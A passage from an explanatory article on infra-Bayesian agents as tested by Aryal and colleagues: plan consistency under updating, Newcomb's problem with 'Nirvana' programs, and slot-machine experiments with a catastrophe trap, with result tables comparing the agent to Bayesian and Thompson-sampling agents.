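The agent plans to take the risky option. If it then sees green and updates A and B separately, the worst case for the risky option becomes 0 and the agent switches to the safe one. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. As Aryal and colleagues explain, one is a scale, which falls when the distribution made the observation improbable, and the other is an offset, which records what the agent would have earned in the branches that didn't happen. After green, A values an option at 0.45 plus 0.1 times its payoff, and B at 0.05 plus 0.9 times its payoff. These are the figures in the table, so the agent keeps to its plan. (A final rescaling, the same for both options, doesn't affect the choice.)

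Aryal and colleagues encode Newcomb's problem by letting the hypothesis depend on the policy. Their agent's one-boxing also depends on the predictor's accuracy, which they supplied in advance. Suppose the agent knew only that the accuracy lies somewhere between 50% and 100%. With their prizes of 10 and 1, its average rewards would be

| Policy | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 100% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
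| Always both boxes | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| One box half the time | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always one box | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The agent that tosses a coin has the best worst case. If it knew the accuracy was at least 90%, it would always take one box, which guarantees 9.

A set can also encode a perfect predictor without referring to the policy. One such set contains Full-or-stop and Empty-or-stop, the two programs that end if the player acts against the forecast. The agent treats such an ending as infinitely good, an outcome infra-Bayesian theorists call Nirvana. One-boxing then earns $1,000,000 under the first program and an infinite reward under the second. Its worst case is therefore $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. With these programs, AIXI took one box when an ending was worth nothing and two when it was worth the missing payout. An agent that considers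 only the worst case ignores any program whose forecast it would refute, as the story requires. But the designer has to specify the infinite reward, and no observation could teach it to the agent.

### The slot machine experiments

The other experiments by Aryal and colleagues test learning and caution on slot machines, without a predictor. In the first, they gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single distribution and compared it with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four pairs of machines. The two agents behaved identically, as the theory requires.

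In the second, where the machines' chances may change in every round, the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is smaller than it looks. The Bayesian agents were certain of one extreme combination of chances, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the same machine as the infra-Bayesian agent.

The third experiment involves a trap. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world each play of the better machine also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which machine is better, but none to whether the world is risky. The table shows the share of runs with a catastrophe, and the regret, which is how much less the agent could expect to earn than an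 agent that knew the true world.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophes | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, expects 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, expects 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
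| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, expects 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The figures are for runs of 100 plays, with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each play of the trap. The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent with a very wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. When nearly every world is safe, it plays the worse machine almost every time and gives up about 0.4 per play. Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as a proof of concept. It handles only small sets of hypotheses and only decisions without lasting consequences, and they had to specify both kinds of world in advance, including the trap.
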